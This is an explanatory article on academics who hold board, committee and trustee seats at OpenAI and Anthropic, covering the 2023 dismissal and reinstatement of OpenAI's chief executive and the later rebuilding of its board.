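# Academics on the Boards and Safety Committees of Frontier AI Companies

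## Which academics hold these seats, and what kinds of seat are there?

A small number of university researchers and policy scholars hold formal governance roles at frontier AI companies, which develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. The best known is Zico Kolter, a computer scientist who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University. Since 2024 he has chaired the Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, which can halt the release of a new model it judges unsafe. According to the university's *Carnegie Mellon’s Kolter Joins OpenAI Board of Directors, Safety and Security Committee*, he works mostly on AI safety and the robustness of machine learning systems, and in 2023 his team showed how automated optimisation could get past the safeguards of large language models.

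OpenAI has two boards, one for the nonprofit that controls it and one for the business. O'Brien (2025) reports in *The professor leading OpenAI’s safety panel* that Kolter sits on the nonprofit's board, leads a four-person committee drawn from it, and may attend every meeting of the business's board as a non-member. He therefore holds three kinds of seat, each with different rights. Two other kinds exist elsewhere: trustee, with the power to elect a company's directors, and member of a panel that only gives advice. Press reports tend not to distinguish between these roles, and a phrase like "oversees safety" can describe someone with a vote on dismissing the chief executive or someone who can only give advice.

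### What a board is, and to whom it answers

A corporation's board of directors chooses the chief executive and oversees the leadership team, but does not run the business from day to day. In an ordinary company, stockholders elect the directors and can remove them, and directors often receive part of their pay in shares. *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, Anthropic's explanation of its own governance, adds that only stockholders can sue directors for failing in their duties. Anthropic concludes that every important accountability mechanism in corporate law pushes directors towards stockholders' financial interests.

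A director owes two fiduciary duties. The duty of care requires her to inform herself and pay proper attention before deciding, and the duty of loyalty requires her to put the organisation and its purpose ahead of her own interests. A professor who becomes a director owes both in full, as any other director does. These duties are the main legal difference between a director and an adviser.

Two legal forms change what directors must consider. One is the public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests with a stated public purpose. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files before selling shares to the public, says its directors must balance the financial interests of stockholders, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the company's declared purpose. That purpose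 is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. Anthropic points out in its account of the trust that directors may weigh the public's interests, but the public cannot elect, remove or sue them.

A nonprofit parent goes further, at least on paper, because it has no stockholders and its directors owe their duties to its charitable purpose. In the United States, state attorneys general supervise charities. OpenAI's nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, controls OpenAI Group, the public benefit corporation that has run the business since October 2025. OpenAI needed the attorneys general of California and Delaware to accept that arrangement, and it gave them a set of commitments, the restructuring agreements. O'Brien describes their core as a promise to put safety and security decisions before financial ones. He also writes that the business is "technically"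 under the nonprofit's control, a fair warning that legal and practical control may differ.

### Five kinds of seat

**Voting director.** Stockholders appoint and remove the directors of an ordinary company, but a nonprofit has no stockholders, so its sitting directors usually choose new ones. A director receives the board's papers, can question management and can ask for the records needed to do the job. Each director has one vote, so she can stop a project or dismiss a chief executive only if enough colleagues vote the same way. An academic on a board of eight or ten people therefore depends heavily on persuading the others.

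A **member of a board committee** belongs to a smaller group of directors that handles part of the board's work. The board normally decides who joins, who leaves and what the committee may do, so the seat formally ranks below a directorship. In practice it can be the stronger position, because committee members see material in more detail than the full board does and each has more influence. When OpenAI's committee had four members, Kolter held a quarter of the votes on whether to release a model. His authority is also harder to revoke than a committee chair's usually is, because the restructuring agreements depend on it. O'Brien notes that Kolter is the only person named in California's memorandum with OpenAI apart from the attorney general, Rob Bonta.

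**Trustees who elect directors** sit on Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a five-seat body separate from the company's board. The trust owns a special class of stock that has no monetary value but lets it elect and remove a majority of the company's directors. Anthropic's board chose the first trustees, and the trustees have since elected their own successors to one-year terms. Trustees must receive notice of certain actions that could significantly alter the company, and they advise its leaders on major decisions.

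It is less clear what a trustee can block. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out that the powers in the registration statement do not include dismissing the chief executive. If the trustees object to a model's release, they can argue with management. If that fails, they can remove the directors they elected and install others, and the new majority could then overrule or replace the chief executive. This power is very large but slow, so it is better suited to a lasting disagreement than to a launch planned for next week. Anthropic likewise expects the trust to concern itself with long-range questions and leave ordinary commercial decisions alone. Whether a trustee has less power than a director therefore depends on whether the dispute is urgent or lasting.

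A **board observer** may attend board meetings and receive papers but has no vote. The observer's rights are granted by an agreement, and the company can usually end them on that agreement's terms. Kolter's rights come from the memorandum with Bonta, which gives him "full observation rights" at OpenAI Group's board and access to the information that board gets about AI safety decisions, so OpenAI presumably cannot withdraw them on its own. An observer seat is useful mainly in combination with another seat. Kolter can learn at OpenAI Group's board meetings what the company intends, and then act on it as chair of the nonprofit's committee.

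**Member of an advisory panel.** The company picks the panel's members, decides what to show them and can dissolve the panel. Members owe no fiduciary duties and cannot block decisions, but they can resign, publicly if they choose. Their advice can still shape a company, particularly when it comes early. Anthropic credits John Morley of Yale Law School, and Noah Feldman and Seth Berman, whom it lists under Harvard Law School and the firm Ethical Compass Advisors, with helping to design its trust and search the design for weaknesses. They didn't need a seat to do that work, and it gave them no say over how the trustees later used their powers.

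### Who sits where

The table covers safety-related seats at OpenAI and Anthropic, the two companies that have set up special bodies for safety oversight. It lists people with university posts and comparable researchers from think tanks and nonprofits. The trustees listed are those named in late October 2026 in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026). The table leaves out a fourth trustee, the trust's chair Neil Buddy Shah, because he runs a global health organisation and is neither an academic nor a comparable researcher.

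| Company | Person | Seat | University or research post | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Zico Kolter | Director of the OpenAI Foundation; chair of the Safety and Security Committee; observer on OpenAI Group's board | Professor and head of the machine learning department, Carnegie Mellon University | August 2024 |
| OpenAI | Paul Christiano | Director of the OpenAI Foundation; member of the Safety and Security Committee; observer on OpenAI Group's board | Founder of the Alignment Research Center (nonprofit); adviser at a US government AI testing centre | 2026 |
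| Anthropic | Christopher Stubbs | Trustee, Long-Term Benefit Trust | Professor of physics and of astronomy, Harvard University | October 2026 |
| Anthropic | Ben Bernanke | Trustee, Long-Term Benefit Trust | Distinguished Fellow, Brookings Institution (think tank); formerly Princeton University | July 2026 |
| Anthropic | Richard Fontaine | Trustee, Long-Term Benefit Trust | Chief executive, Center for a New American Security (think tank) | 2025 |

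Kolter and Stubbs are the working professors here, and the two companies seem to want different things from them. Kolter studies how AI systems fail. Stubbs is an experimental physicist who was Harvard's dean of science from 2018 to 2024. CNA's *Anthropic adds former Harvard science dean to oversight body* identifies him as part of the team that helped discover the accelerating expansion of the universe. He also belongs to JASON, a group of independent scientists who advise the US government on defence and technology. His link with AI is as a user and teacher. Kahn reports that he works with AI tools daily and has written about the difficulty of reproducing research when a model can answer the same question in different ways. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, praised his record of following evidence against prevailing opinion, which is a case for his judgement and independence of mind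 rather than a claim that he could audit a safety evaluation himself. He may not need to, since a trustee's main task is choosing directors.

Anthropic appointed Bernanke for similar reasons. He was an academic economist for more than two decades before he chaired the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, through the 2008 financial crisis. Anthropic (2026) said he could help it anticipate how AI will affect workers and economies. It also cited Fontaine's national security experience as the reason for selecting him. Both now work at think tanks, so neither is an academic in the strict sense of holding a university post.

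Christiano is the technical specialist among the non-professors. He led OpenAI's research on alignment, which means getting AI systems to act as people intend, from 2017 to 2021. He was later one of the first five trustees at Anthropic, so he has held oversight seats at both companies. He also advises the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government body that evaluates frontier models. The OpenAI Foundation says that in his government role he will recuse himself (stand aside because of a conflict of interest) from everything to do with OpenAI and from all model evaluations. The government therefore loses the help of one of the field's best-known researchers on the work he knows best.

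Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the California Supreme Court who had led an international studies institute at Stanford University, became a trustee in January 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). In August he left the trust to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer, and Kahn reports that the seat was still vacant in October. Nothing suggests impropriety, but within about seven months he went from overseeing the company from outside to being one of its executives. Trustees hold no equity in Anthropic, which protects their independence while they serve, but this rule evidently does not prevent them from taking a job at the company afterwards.

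OpenAI's professor sits on a board, while Anthropic's belongs to the separate body that elects most of Anthropic's board. Judging from the list in Anthropic's announcement of Chris Liddell's appointment and from later reports, Anthropic's directors are two of its founders, an investor, technology and pharmaceutical executives, and Liddell, a former White House official. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026), a Reuters report, names the members of the board's safety and risk committee as Liddell and Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and describes neither as an academic.

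One reason to distinguish safety seats from ordinary directorships is that a scientist can serve for years on a technology company's board, dealing with accounts, pay and acquisitions, without any special responsibility for what its models do. Such a scientist has the same vote as any other director when a safety question reaches the full board, but lacks a mandate to look for such questions and the reports and staff time that come with it. A company can also staff a safety committee entirely with business people and officials.

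### The White House accord

In September 2026 the idea of a board committee for AI safety spread beyond the companies that already had one. On 29 September President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary statement (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The six leaders were Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceX (which signed for xAI), Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia and Sundar Pichai of Google (CBS News, *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*). Microsoft, the French developer Mistral and the Chinese developers are not among the six.

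The accord sets out four layers of control. Each company monitors its models during training and use; an internal team checks that the monitoring works; an outside auditor or evaluator checks it again; and the board receives the results. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reproduces the wording of the last layer, which commits each company to name "an independent committee of the board of directors" to supervise the controls, hear from the internal teams and the auditors, and make sure that someone fixes the problems they identify. The design closely resembles how large companies handle their accounts, where internal and external auditors report to an audit committee of the board.

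The clause allows academics to serve on the committee but does not require their appointment. It does not require any member to understand AI or come from outside business. It also does not give the committee authority to stop a release, which OpenAI's committee has. A committee that receives reports and insists on repairs could be quite effective with determined members and good auditors, but Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord establishes no common auditor and no single method of testing. Much would depend on what each company's own auditor chose to examine.

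OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee predates the accord by two years and already appears to fit the clause, although it belongs to the nonprofit's board, not the business's. Anthropic disclosed its safety and risk committee in the registration statement of 26 October, four weeks after the signing. The Reuters report does not connect the two events, and the timing alone is not enough to tell whether the accord led to the committee.

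Nvidia's case is a poorer match. According to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Board Forms National Security, Export Control Panel* (2026), which relays other outlets' reporting, Nvidia's board created a standing committee on national security and export controls on 17 November. Its members are the directors Suzanne Nora Johnson, Stephen C. Neal and John O. Dabiri, and the article doesn't give a university post for any of them. The committee deals with where Nvidia's chips go and whether its sales comply with trade rules. The accord's clause concerns how models behave, and the article doesn't present the committee as a response to it.

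A federal task force under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, first met on 15 October. CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews* reports that Clayton and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, will lead a working group on carrying out the accord, and that the White House has set up the task force for 120 days, which would take it into February 2027. Clayton said the task force's members had laid out a path for making sure that the companies implement what they signed, and that the Federal Trade Commission or the Justice Department would deal with any wrongdoing. But failing to appoint a committee under a voluntary accord is not in itself unlawful, so for now the companies' own boards decide whether to form one and whether to put a professor on it.

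## What happened to OpenAI's researcher directors in November 2023?

On Friday 17 November 2023, the board of OpenAI's nonprofit used its legal power to dismiss the company's chief executive, Sam Altman. The following Tuesday it agreed to rehire him, and two of the directors who had voted to dismiss him, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, lost their seats. Toner worked at a university policy centre, and both had joined the board as independent directors.

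### How a grant led to a board seat

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory. In March 2017 it gained a donor, Open Philanthropy, that wanted a say in its decisions. Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI general support* (2017) describes a grant of $30 million over three years and a seat on OpenAI's board for Open Philanthropy's executive director, Holden Karnofsky. He and one other director would oversee OpenAI's work on safety and governance.

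The grantmaker expected more benefit from the partnership than from the money. It saw OpenAI and DeepMind as the two leading laboratories openly trying to build transformative AI. It also thought nobody could plan ten years ahead in this field, so it wanted to be close to one of the two laboratories when the important choices came. Karnofsky planned to visit about once a week and to argue for alignment research, the study of future policy problems and good basic research.

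Open Philanthropy also disclosed that two of its advisers, the OpenAI researchers Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, shared a house with Karnofsky, and that Karnofsky was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. The Amodeis later helped found Anthropic, and OpenAI's lawyers brought up these ties eight years after the disclosure.

The bargain had critics from the start. Hoffman (2017) reasoned in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive* that if the money made little difference to OpenAI, OpenAI must be getting something else, which he thought was the public backing of a funder known for taking AI risk seriously. By his count, the grant was larger than all of the funder's other AI safety grants combined. One of Open Philanthropy's own questions for its later reviews was whether the partnership had concretely changed what OpenAI did.

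McCauley, a technology entrepreneur, joined the board in November 2018. Toner followed in September 2021, after the three-year grant had ended. She was director of strategy at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and had earlier worked at Open Philanthropy. In its announcement, OpenAI (2021) described her as an expert on AI policy and China, and mentioned a recent paper in which she had called for new ways of testing AI models and for sharing information about accidents. Altman welcomed her "emphasis on safety". OpenAI therefore knew when it appointed her that she wanted more outside checks on AI.

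### Six directors and a duty to humanity

By the autumn of 2023 the board had six members. The Economist's *OpenAI’s weird governance structure meant investors had no say* lists three co-founders (Altman, Greg Brockman and the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever) and three independent directors (Toner, McCauley and Adam D'Angelo, a co-founder of the question-and-answer site Quora). Investors had no seat, and under OpenAI's charter the directors were to represent the interests of "humanity" instead.

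The board was also responsible for deciding when OpenAI had reached artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of tasks. Microsoft's licence covered only technology from before that point, so in principle the board's six members could deny the company's most important investor access to its most valuable product. Piedmont Exedra, a local news outlet that covered the later trial, reported that Microsoft invested $10 billion in 2023.

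No one seriously disputes that the board could dismiss its chief executive. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Elon Musk's lawyers hired as an expert witness, testified that a nonprofit's directors may properly dismiss a chief executive if they decide he is not advancing the mission. The independent directors held no equity in OpenAI, so they stood to lose nothing financially by dismissing him.

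The three independent directors on the six-member board could only tie a vote, so they needed one of the founders to join them against Altman, and Sutskever did. In the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, his sworn evidence of October 2025 in Musk's lawsuit, he said that he had considered Altman's removal for at least a year but had not thought it feasible until a run of departures left a board whose majority was "not obviously friendly with Sam". One of those who left was Shivon Zilis, an associate of Musk's. Brockman testified that she went when Musk started his own AI company, according to KTVU's *Live updates* from the trial. The directors thus gained the power to remove Altman partly by accident, because nobody had yet filled the vacancies.

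### The memo

Sutskever took his concerns to Toner first, and she later called this the starting point of the decision. He then spoke with all three independent directors, and one of them, most likely D'Angelo, asked whether he had screenshots to support his claims. He wrote a 52-page memo and on its first page accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting his executives against one another. Most or all of the screenshots came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. Sutskever wrote a second memo, about Brockman.

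Sutskever sent the memo on Altman only to the independent directors, in an email that disappeared after being read. He kept it from Altman because he believed that if Altman learned of the discussions, he "would just find a way to make them disappear". Altman had meanwhile tried to have Toner removed from the board over a paper she had co-written, and Sutskever had at one point supported her removal.

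### Five days

On Friday the four directors announced their decision in a statement that OpenAI (2023) published. The only reason it gave was that Altman had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board", which had hindered the board's work. It gave no example of what he had concealed or misstated. The board made Murati interim chief executive and removed Brockman as chairman. It expected Brockman to keep his job, but he resigned the same day. SiliconANGLE's *AI coup* (2023) relayed a report that three more people had left, including Jakub Pachocki, the director of research.

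The directors soon met the executive team. Sutskever recalled the executives saying that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that its destruction would be inconsistent with its mission. He recalled Toner replying, in effect, that it would be consistent. McCauley testified that she and others also heard that Altman and Brockman had called employees to say there had been "an evil coup".

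That weekend the directors also held a call with Anthropic's leaders about a merger in which Anthropic would have taken over OpenAI's leadership. Sutskever testified that he was very unhappy about the idea, but that his colleagues were much more supportive and Toner seemed the most supportive of all. The talks ended very quickly after Anthropic raised practical obstacles. In a public reply quoted by the Marketing AI Institute, Toner called this testimony false. She said that she had not arranged the call, and she disagreed that the other directors had favoured a merger. Before raising the subject at the deposition, OpenAI's lawyer asked about Toner's past association with Open Philanthropy, Karnofsky's marriage to Daniela Amodei and the Amodeis' place at Anthropic. The questions suggested a conflict of interest, but Sutskever's answers established only that the people knew one another.

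Murati changed her position fastest. She had supplied the evidence in the memo and accepted Altman's job, but according to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*, a contemporary account of the shake-up, she championed the effort to reinstate him. She also stayed in touch with him, and the jury at the trial saw messages in which he asked her whether things were moving in a good or bad direction and she answered, "Sam this is very bad." On Sunday the board replaced her with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming site Twitch and the second interim chief executive in three days.

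Microsoft then announced that it had hired Altman and Brockman to lead a new AI department, Good Morning America reported. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, later testified that he had offered to create a project for the two men and any employees who left with them, to stop OpenAI from collapsing. More than 90% of OpenAI's staff threatened to quit, according to OODA Loop's *Former OpenAI board member calls for audits of top AI companies*. Sutskever signed a letter supporting Altman's return and testified that he did so to try to save the company.

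On Tuesday 21 November the board gave way and decided to rehire Altman and Brockman. *Altman Testifies in OpenAI Trial, Fires Back at Accusations of Cofounder Musk* (Luciano-Adams, 2026) reports that Musk's lawyer pressed Altman at the trial about his conditions for returning, which included that the old board leave and that a new one be vetted with Nadella's approval. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. Altman and Brockman did not regain their seats at that stage, and D'Angelo stayed on with two new directors, Bret Taylor and Larry Summers.

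D'Angelo kept his seat even though he had voted with the others and had probably asked for the memo, so a vote against Altman was not by itself enough to remove a director. IMD's *OpenAI*, a commentary written that week, notes that all three who left were known for their concern about AI's possible harms. Not enough is public about the terms of the settlement to tell whether that was why they left.

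### The law firm's review

On 8 December the new board's special committee, which Taylor and Summers chaired, hired the law firm WilmerHale to examine what had happened. The firm interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. In March 2024 the board said it had full confidence in Altman and gave him back his board seat. It released a summary of the findings but not the report itself, according to OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors as investigation into his ouster* (2024).

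The summary OpenAI published with its announcement is more favourable to the old board than is commonly thought. WilmerHale found that the statement of 17 November accurately described the board's decision and reasons, and that the board had acted within its broad discretion. Taylor added that the directors had acted in good faith. But the firm found that they had acted on a shortened timetable, without warning important stakeholders, conducting a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to respond. They had expected the dismissal to ease problems within management and had not foreseen that it would destabilise the company.

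According to the summary, WilmerHale found that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". This is a narrow conclusion, because a board may dismiss a chief executive it no longer trusts even when nothing he has done obliges it to. Good Morning America reported the finding as being that the removal "wasn't warranted", a stronger claim that would have meant the directors were wrong. WilmerHale's published wording leaves open the possibility that they made a permissible choice that other directors would not have made.

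WilmerHale also found that the decision did not arise from concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development, OpenAI's finances, or its statements to investors and customers. This shows only that the directors did not dismiss Altman because they thought a particular product was dangerous, although people often cite it as proof that the crisis had nothing to do with safety. A board that oversees safety from outside relies on what the chief executive tells it, including about safety reviews, so if it stops believing him, it has a safety problem even when it has no complaint about any model.

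The review's main weakness is that outsiders cannot check it, because they do not know which statements by Altman the lawyers examined or how they judged them. Taylor and Summers, who announced its findings, owed their board seats to the agreement that brought Altman back. According to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI has ‘full confidence’ in CEO Sam Altman after investigation* (2024), both Taylor's new company and D'Angelo's Quora ran chatbots that relied partly on OpenAI's technology. These ties do not make the findings false, and Sutskever testified that he had no reason to doubt Taylor's or Summers's independence. When OpenAI's lawyer asked him about the integrity of the review, he said he had been too far removed from it to judge.

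### The exchange in The Economist

Toner and McCauley responded to the findings immediately. In a joint statement quoted in Techlife News' *OpenAI has full confidence in CEO Sam Altman after investigation* (2024), they wished the new board well and said they had told the investigators that "deception, manipulation, and resistance to thorough oversight should be unacceptable".

Two months later, in an Economist article titled *AI firms mustn't govern themselves, say ex-members of OpenAI's board*, Toner and McCauley (2024) wrote that they had joined OpenAI "cautiously optimistic" that its unusual structure could be a model for others. Experience had persuaded them that self-governance cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives, and they called on governments to regulate the industry. Their argument has some force because they had been prepared to give a company's own safeguards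 a chance before the crisis, and had spent two and five years respectively inside the best-known example.

Taylor and Summers replied in the same magazine that they did "not accept the claims" about events at OpenAI. They pointed out that the former board, including Toner and McCauley, had asked them to serve, and that their first step had been to commission an outside review. This fairly answers any suggestion that the new directors were uninterested in the facts, but it relies on a report they had chosen not to publish. It also does not answer the former directors' broader point. Even if WilmerHale was right about Altman, a board had still lawfully used its most important power and then reversed itself within days under pressure from staff and an investor.

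### What witnesses said under oath

Much more became public through Musk's lawsuit against Altman, Brockman, OpenAI and Microsoft. Musk, a co-founder and early donor, claimed that OpenAI's leaders had betrayed its charitable purpose to enrich themselves. His lawyers used the events of 2023 to argue that the nonprofit's board had not truly been in control. In May 2026, jurors in Oakland, California, watched recorded testimony from both former directors.

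Toner described "a pattern of behavior" with no single cause, involving Altman's honesty, his candour and his resistance to the board's oversight. The Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies* (2026) reports her best-known example, that the directors learned of ChatGPT's November 2022 launch from social media. She said she was used to the board not being informed about things.

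McCauley described "buckets of concerns" and repeated crises that she attributed to Altman's conduct. She said OpenAI's structure could resist investors only if its leaders kept the board informed, and that she and her colleagues had come to doubt what Altman told them. They were also hearing that others in the company had begun to copy his behaviour.

Murati's evidence matters most on the facts because she had worked with Altman every day. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026) quotes her complaint about Altman "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person". According to Futurism, she also testified that Altman had once wrongly told her that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip review by an internal safety board. This appears to be the episode that Sutskever's memo records under a heading about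 lying to Murati. Even if her account is right, it does not show whether Altman knew that what he told her was false.

Altman told the jury that he had not been trying to deceive the board and felt bad about what he called misunderstandings. He also described a breakdown of trust and "a big difference of opinion" between himself and the directors.

Sutskever's deposition supports parts of both accounts. He did not withdraw his opinion of Altman, but he conceded that he had based it partly on secondhand claims he had not checked. The memo claimed that Altman's previous employer, the start-up investor Y Combinator, had pushed him out for similar behaviour. Sutskever had heard this from Murati, who was relaying a conversation with another executive, Brad Lightcap, and he never asked Lightcap about it. He had also accepted a claim from Murati about Brockman's past without checking it. When OpenAI's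 lawyer asked why, he said checking had not occurred to him. He did not know whether the model in the safety-review story had gone through review. The memo suggested several people the directors might want to question, but he knew of no discussion among the directors about doing so. He said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge".

All these witnesses had something at stake. Toner and McCauley were defending the most controversial decision of their careers, and Altman was defending his job, since Musk wanted the court to remove him. Murati now runs a rival company. Sutskever still had a financial interest in OpenAI when he testified and thought OpenAI was probably paying his lawyers. His admissions about the memo deserve particular weight because they reflect badly on him as well as on the board. Murati and Sutskever, who worked closely with Altman, and Toner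 and McCauley, who mostly did not, described his conduct in broadly similar ways. That agreement carries some weight, but the four accounts are not independent, because much of what Sutskever told the directors had come from Murati.

The verdict did not settle whether Altman was candid with his board, whether the directors were right to dismiss him or whether OpenAI had kept to its mission. On 18 May 2026, after less than two hours, the jury found that Musk had filed his claims too late. The jury was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted its finding and dismissed the claims. Musk said he would appeal. Schizer testified that a board could not tolerate the release of a model without its safety review, even if the model turned out to be safe, but he was assuming that Musk's lawyers would prove the facts, so his opinion does not settle these questions either. Kolter testified for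 OpenAI about its later safety work, but he joined the board in 2024 and could not speak about the crisis from experience.

### Why the directors lost

Toner and McCauley blame the pressure of profit, and the events of those five days show how it reached them. A board makes a company's legal decisions, such as who is chief executive, but it cannot make employees stay. Much of OpenAI's value lay in a few hundred people who knew how to build its models. Most employees will hesitate to take the risk of resigning alone. Microsoft, which could pay for the computing power they needed, removed much of that risk by offering to hire them together under the same leaders. After that, the directors could keep control of OpenAI only if they accepted losing most of its staff.

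Unlike the independent directors, many employees also had a financial interest in the outcome. Josh Achiam, OpenAI's chief futurist, testified in 2026 that his own stake was worth more than $50 million. It is hard to say how strongly money influenced the people who threatened to leave. Some may have been loyal to Altman, and others may have shared the executives' view that the company was about to collapse for no good reason.

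Directors of an ordinary company could hardly defend letting it collapse, but a nonprofit's directors owe their duty to its purpose, which the business could come to endanger. Toner's remark about the mission makes more sense given that duty. Sutskever agreed that he could imagine such a case, but he was sure that November 2023 was not one. The directors had agreed that Altman should go, but they do not seem to have agreed on how much damage they would accept to keep him out. Altman and Brockman had lost their seats, so the other three directors could still have outvoted Sutskever after he changed sides, but the board gave way anyway.

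Altman has accepted much of this explanation. In a 2024 podcast interview that Musk's lawyer played in court, he said that the board had the legal ability to fire him but that "in practice it didn't quite work", and he called this a governance failure. When his own side questioned him again, he pointed out that the old board had fired him, rehired him and appointed its successors. That is formally correct, but these formal actions show little about who is in charge.

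A second explanation is that the directors knew only what managers told them. The ChatGPT launch is the plainest example, but the memo is a better one because even the directors' case against management depended on two senior executives, Sutskever and Murati. When Murati and then Sutskever supported Altman's return, the board lost its two main witnesses and had little evidence of its own to present. The board was also badly informed about the staff. Sutskever had worked among the employees for years and still had not expected them to feel strongly either way. Toner and McCauley, whom he saw infrequently and mostly around board meetings, were even less likely to predict how the staff would react.

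The old directors had some control over this weakness. A board can hire lawyers to interview employees in confidence, as the new board did less than three weeks after the settlement. In March 2024 the new board also set up an anonymous hotline for employees and contractors, so that it could get information without going through the chief executive. The old directors had advisers, whom WilmerHale interviewed, but do not seem to have used them to test the memo's claims. Dependence on management therefore explains why they knew so little at first, but only partly explains why they had not learned more by the time they voted.

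WilmerHale and Sutskever largely agree that the directors handled the decision badly. Sutskever called the process rushed and blamed the directors' inexperience "in board matters". They replaced Altman, a popular chief executive, on a Friday without warning the company's main partner, and the successor they chose was soon working to bring him back. They gave employees a one-phrase explanation that didn't reveal what Altman had done, while the people telephoning employees offered a simpler story.

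Before the vote, the directors had reasons for secrecy and haste. They believed that Altman would defeat any inquiry he heard about, and he had already tried to remove Toner. The majority against him was four to two. If he had replaced her with an ally, the board would have split three to three, and the directors would have lost the majority they needed to remove him. Once Altman was out, they no longer had to hide the inquiry from him and could have given examples, within whatever limits their lawyers and their promises to witnesses imposed. For more than three months, as the Los Angeles Times noted, OpenAI said little about why the directors had acted.

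Poor handling explains the speed of the collapse better than the other two explanations do. A board with checked evidence, a committed successor and a full public explanation might have kept Sutskever's support, and perhaps enough of the staff to make Microsoft's offer less attractive. It is much less certain that such a board would have won, because Microsoft, with billions of dollars invested in OpenAI, would have had the same reason to hire Altman, and the employees would have been just as free to follow him.

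## How was OpenAI's board rebuilt afterwards?

The agreement that ended the crisis left OpenAI's nonprofit with three directors: Bret Taylor as chair, Larry Summers and Adam D'Angelo. They could choose the new directors. By September 2026 the board had eleven members, and D'Angelo was the only one who had served without a break since before the crisis.

### A professor, but no AI safety researcher

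After Toner left, the board still had an academic in Summers, a Harvard professor and former president of the university. Reuters' *Factbox-Who are OpenAI's new board members?* (2024) described him as a former US Treasury secretary, and Taylor as a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce. Summers is an economist, and his public comments on AI were about jobs, as in Confino (2023), *Larry Summers, who more and more thinks ‘ChatGPT is coming for the cognitive class’*. OpenAI does not seem to have claimed that he knew anything about AI safety.

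On 8 March 2024, the board announced the result of WilmerHale's review, gave Altman back his seat and elected three new directors. Sue Desmond-Hellmann had run the Bill and Melinda Gates Foundation, Nicole Seligman had been general counsel of Sony, and Fidji Simo was chief executive of the grocery delivery company Instacart. Desmond-Hellmann, a physician who had led the development of cancer drugs at the biotechnology company Genentech, had also been professor and chancellor of the University of California, San Francisco, from 2009 to 2014.

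OpenAI (2024) said it chose all three because they had led global organisations, dealt with complex regulation, and knew technology, nonprofits and the work of boards. It did not mention AI safety. The choice makes sense as a response to the crisis, since Sutskever had blamed the old directors' inexperience in board matters. Seligman, for example, sat on the boards of three listed companies.

In June the board appointed a director with more relevant experience, Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had led both the National Security Agency and US Cyber Command. OpenAI (2024) called him a leading expert in cybersecurity and put him on the new Safety and Security Committee. Its announcement mentioned no university post. The skills it described were for protecting OpenAI's computers, its customers' data and its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from attackers. Nakasone's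 career had not been about the separate problem of whether a model does what its developers intend.

Toner, McCauley and Sutskever lost their seats in the agreement of 21 November 2023. Their departure left OpenAI's board without a director who did research on AI safety or AI policy for about eight and a half months, until Kolter joined on 8 August 2024. This time OpenAI (2024) gave expertise in AI safety and alignment as the main reason for the appointment, and it called Kolter "an invaluable technical director for our governance".

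The safety committee already existed when Kolter arrived. Its members were Taylor, D'Angelo, Nakasone, Seligman, Altman and technical experts from OpenAI's staff. Kolter was the first specialist on the committee who did not work for the company it was supposed to oversee. He did have other ties to industry, which OpenAI disclosed, as chief expert at the engineering company Bosch and chief technical adviser to Gray Swan, a start-up that works on AI safety and security.

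### Summers leaves and bankers arrive

In January 2025 the board added a financier, Adebayo Ogunlesi, who runs the investment fund Global Infrastructure Partners and is a senior managing director at the asset manager BlackRock. According to *OpenAI adds BlackRock executive to its board*, he joined while OpenAI was considering a change from nonprofit to for-profit status. Taylor praised his skill in "complex and dynamic commercial landscapes". Simo later left the board to become OpenAI's chief executive of applications, much as Cuéllar would leave Anthropic's trust for an executive job.

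Summers resigned on 19 November 2025 because of his relationship with Jeffrey Epstein, the financier and convicted sex offender. US lawmakers had released emails between the two men. *Larry Summers steps down from OpenAI board over Epstein ties* (Metz, 2025) describes the resignation as part of a wider departure from public roles. *Larry Summers resigns from OpenAI board in wake of Epstein email revelations* (Hutchinson, 2025) reports that two days before resigning, Summers said he was "deeply ashamed" of the relationship. The board said it respected his decision and appreciated "the perspective he brought".

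Nothing suggests that Summers left over a disagreement about AI or how OpenAI was run. His departure left Kolter as the only director whom OpenAI had introduced as a working professor. The board did not replace Summers with another academic, and it stayed at eight members until the following summer.

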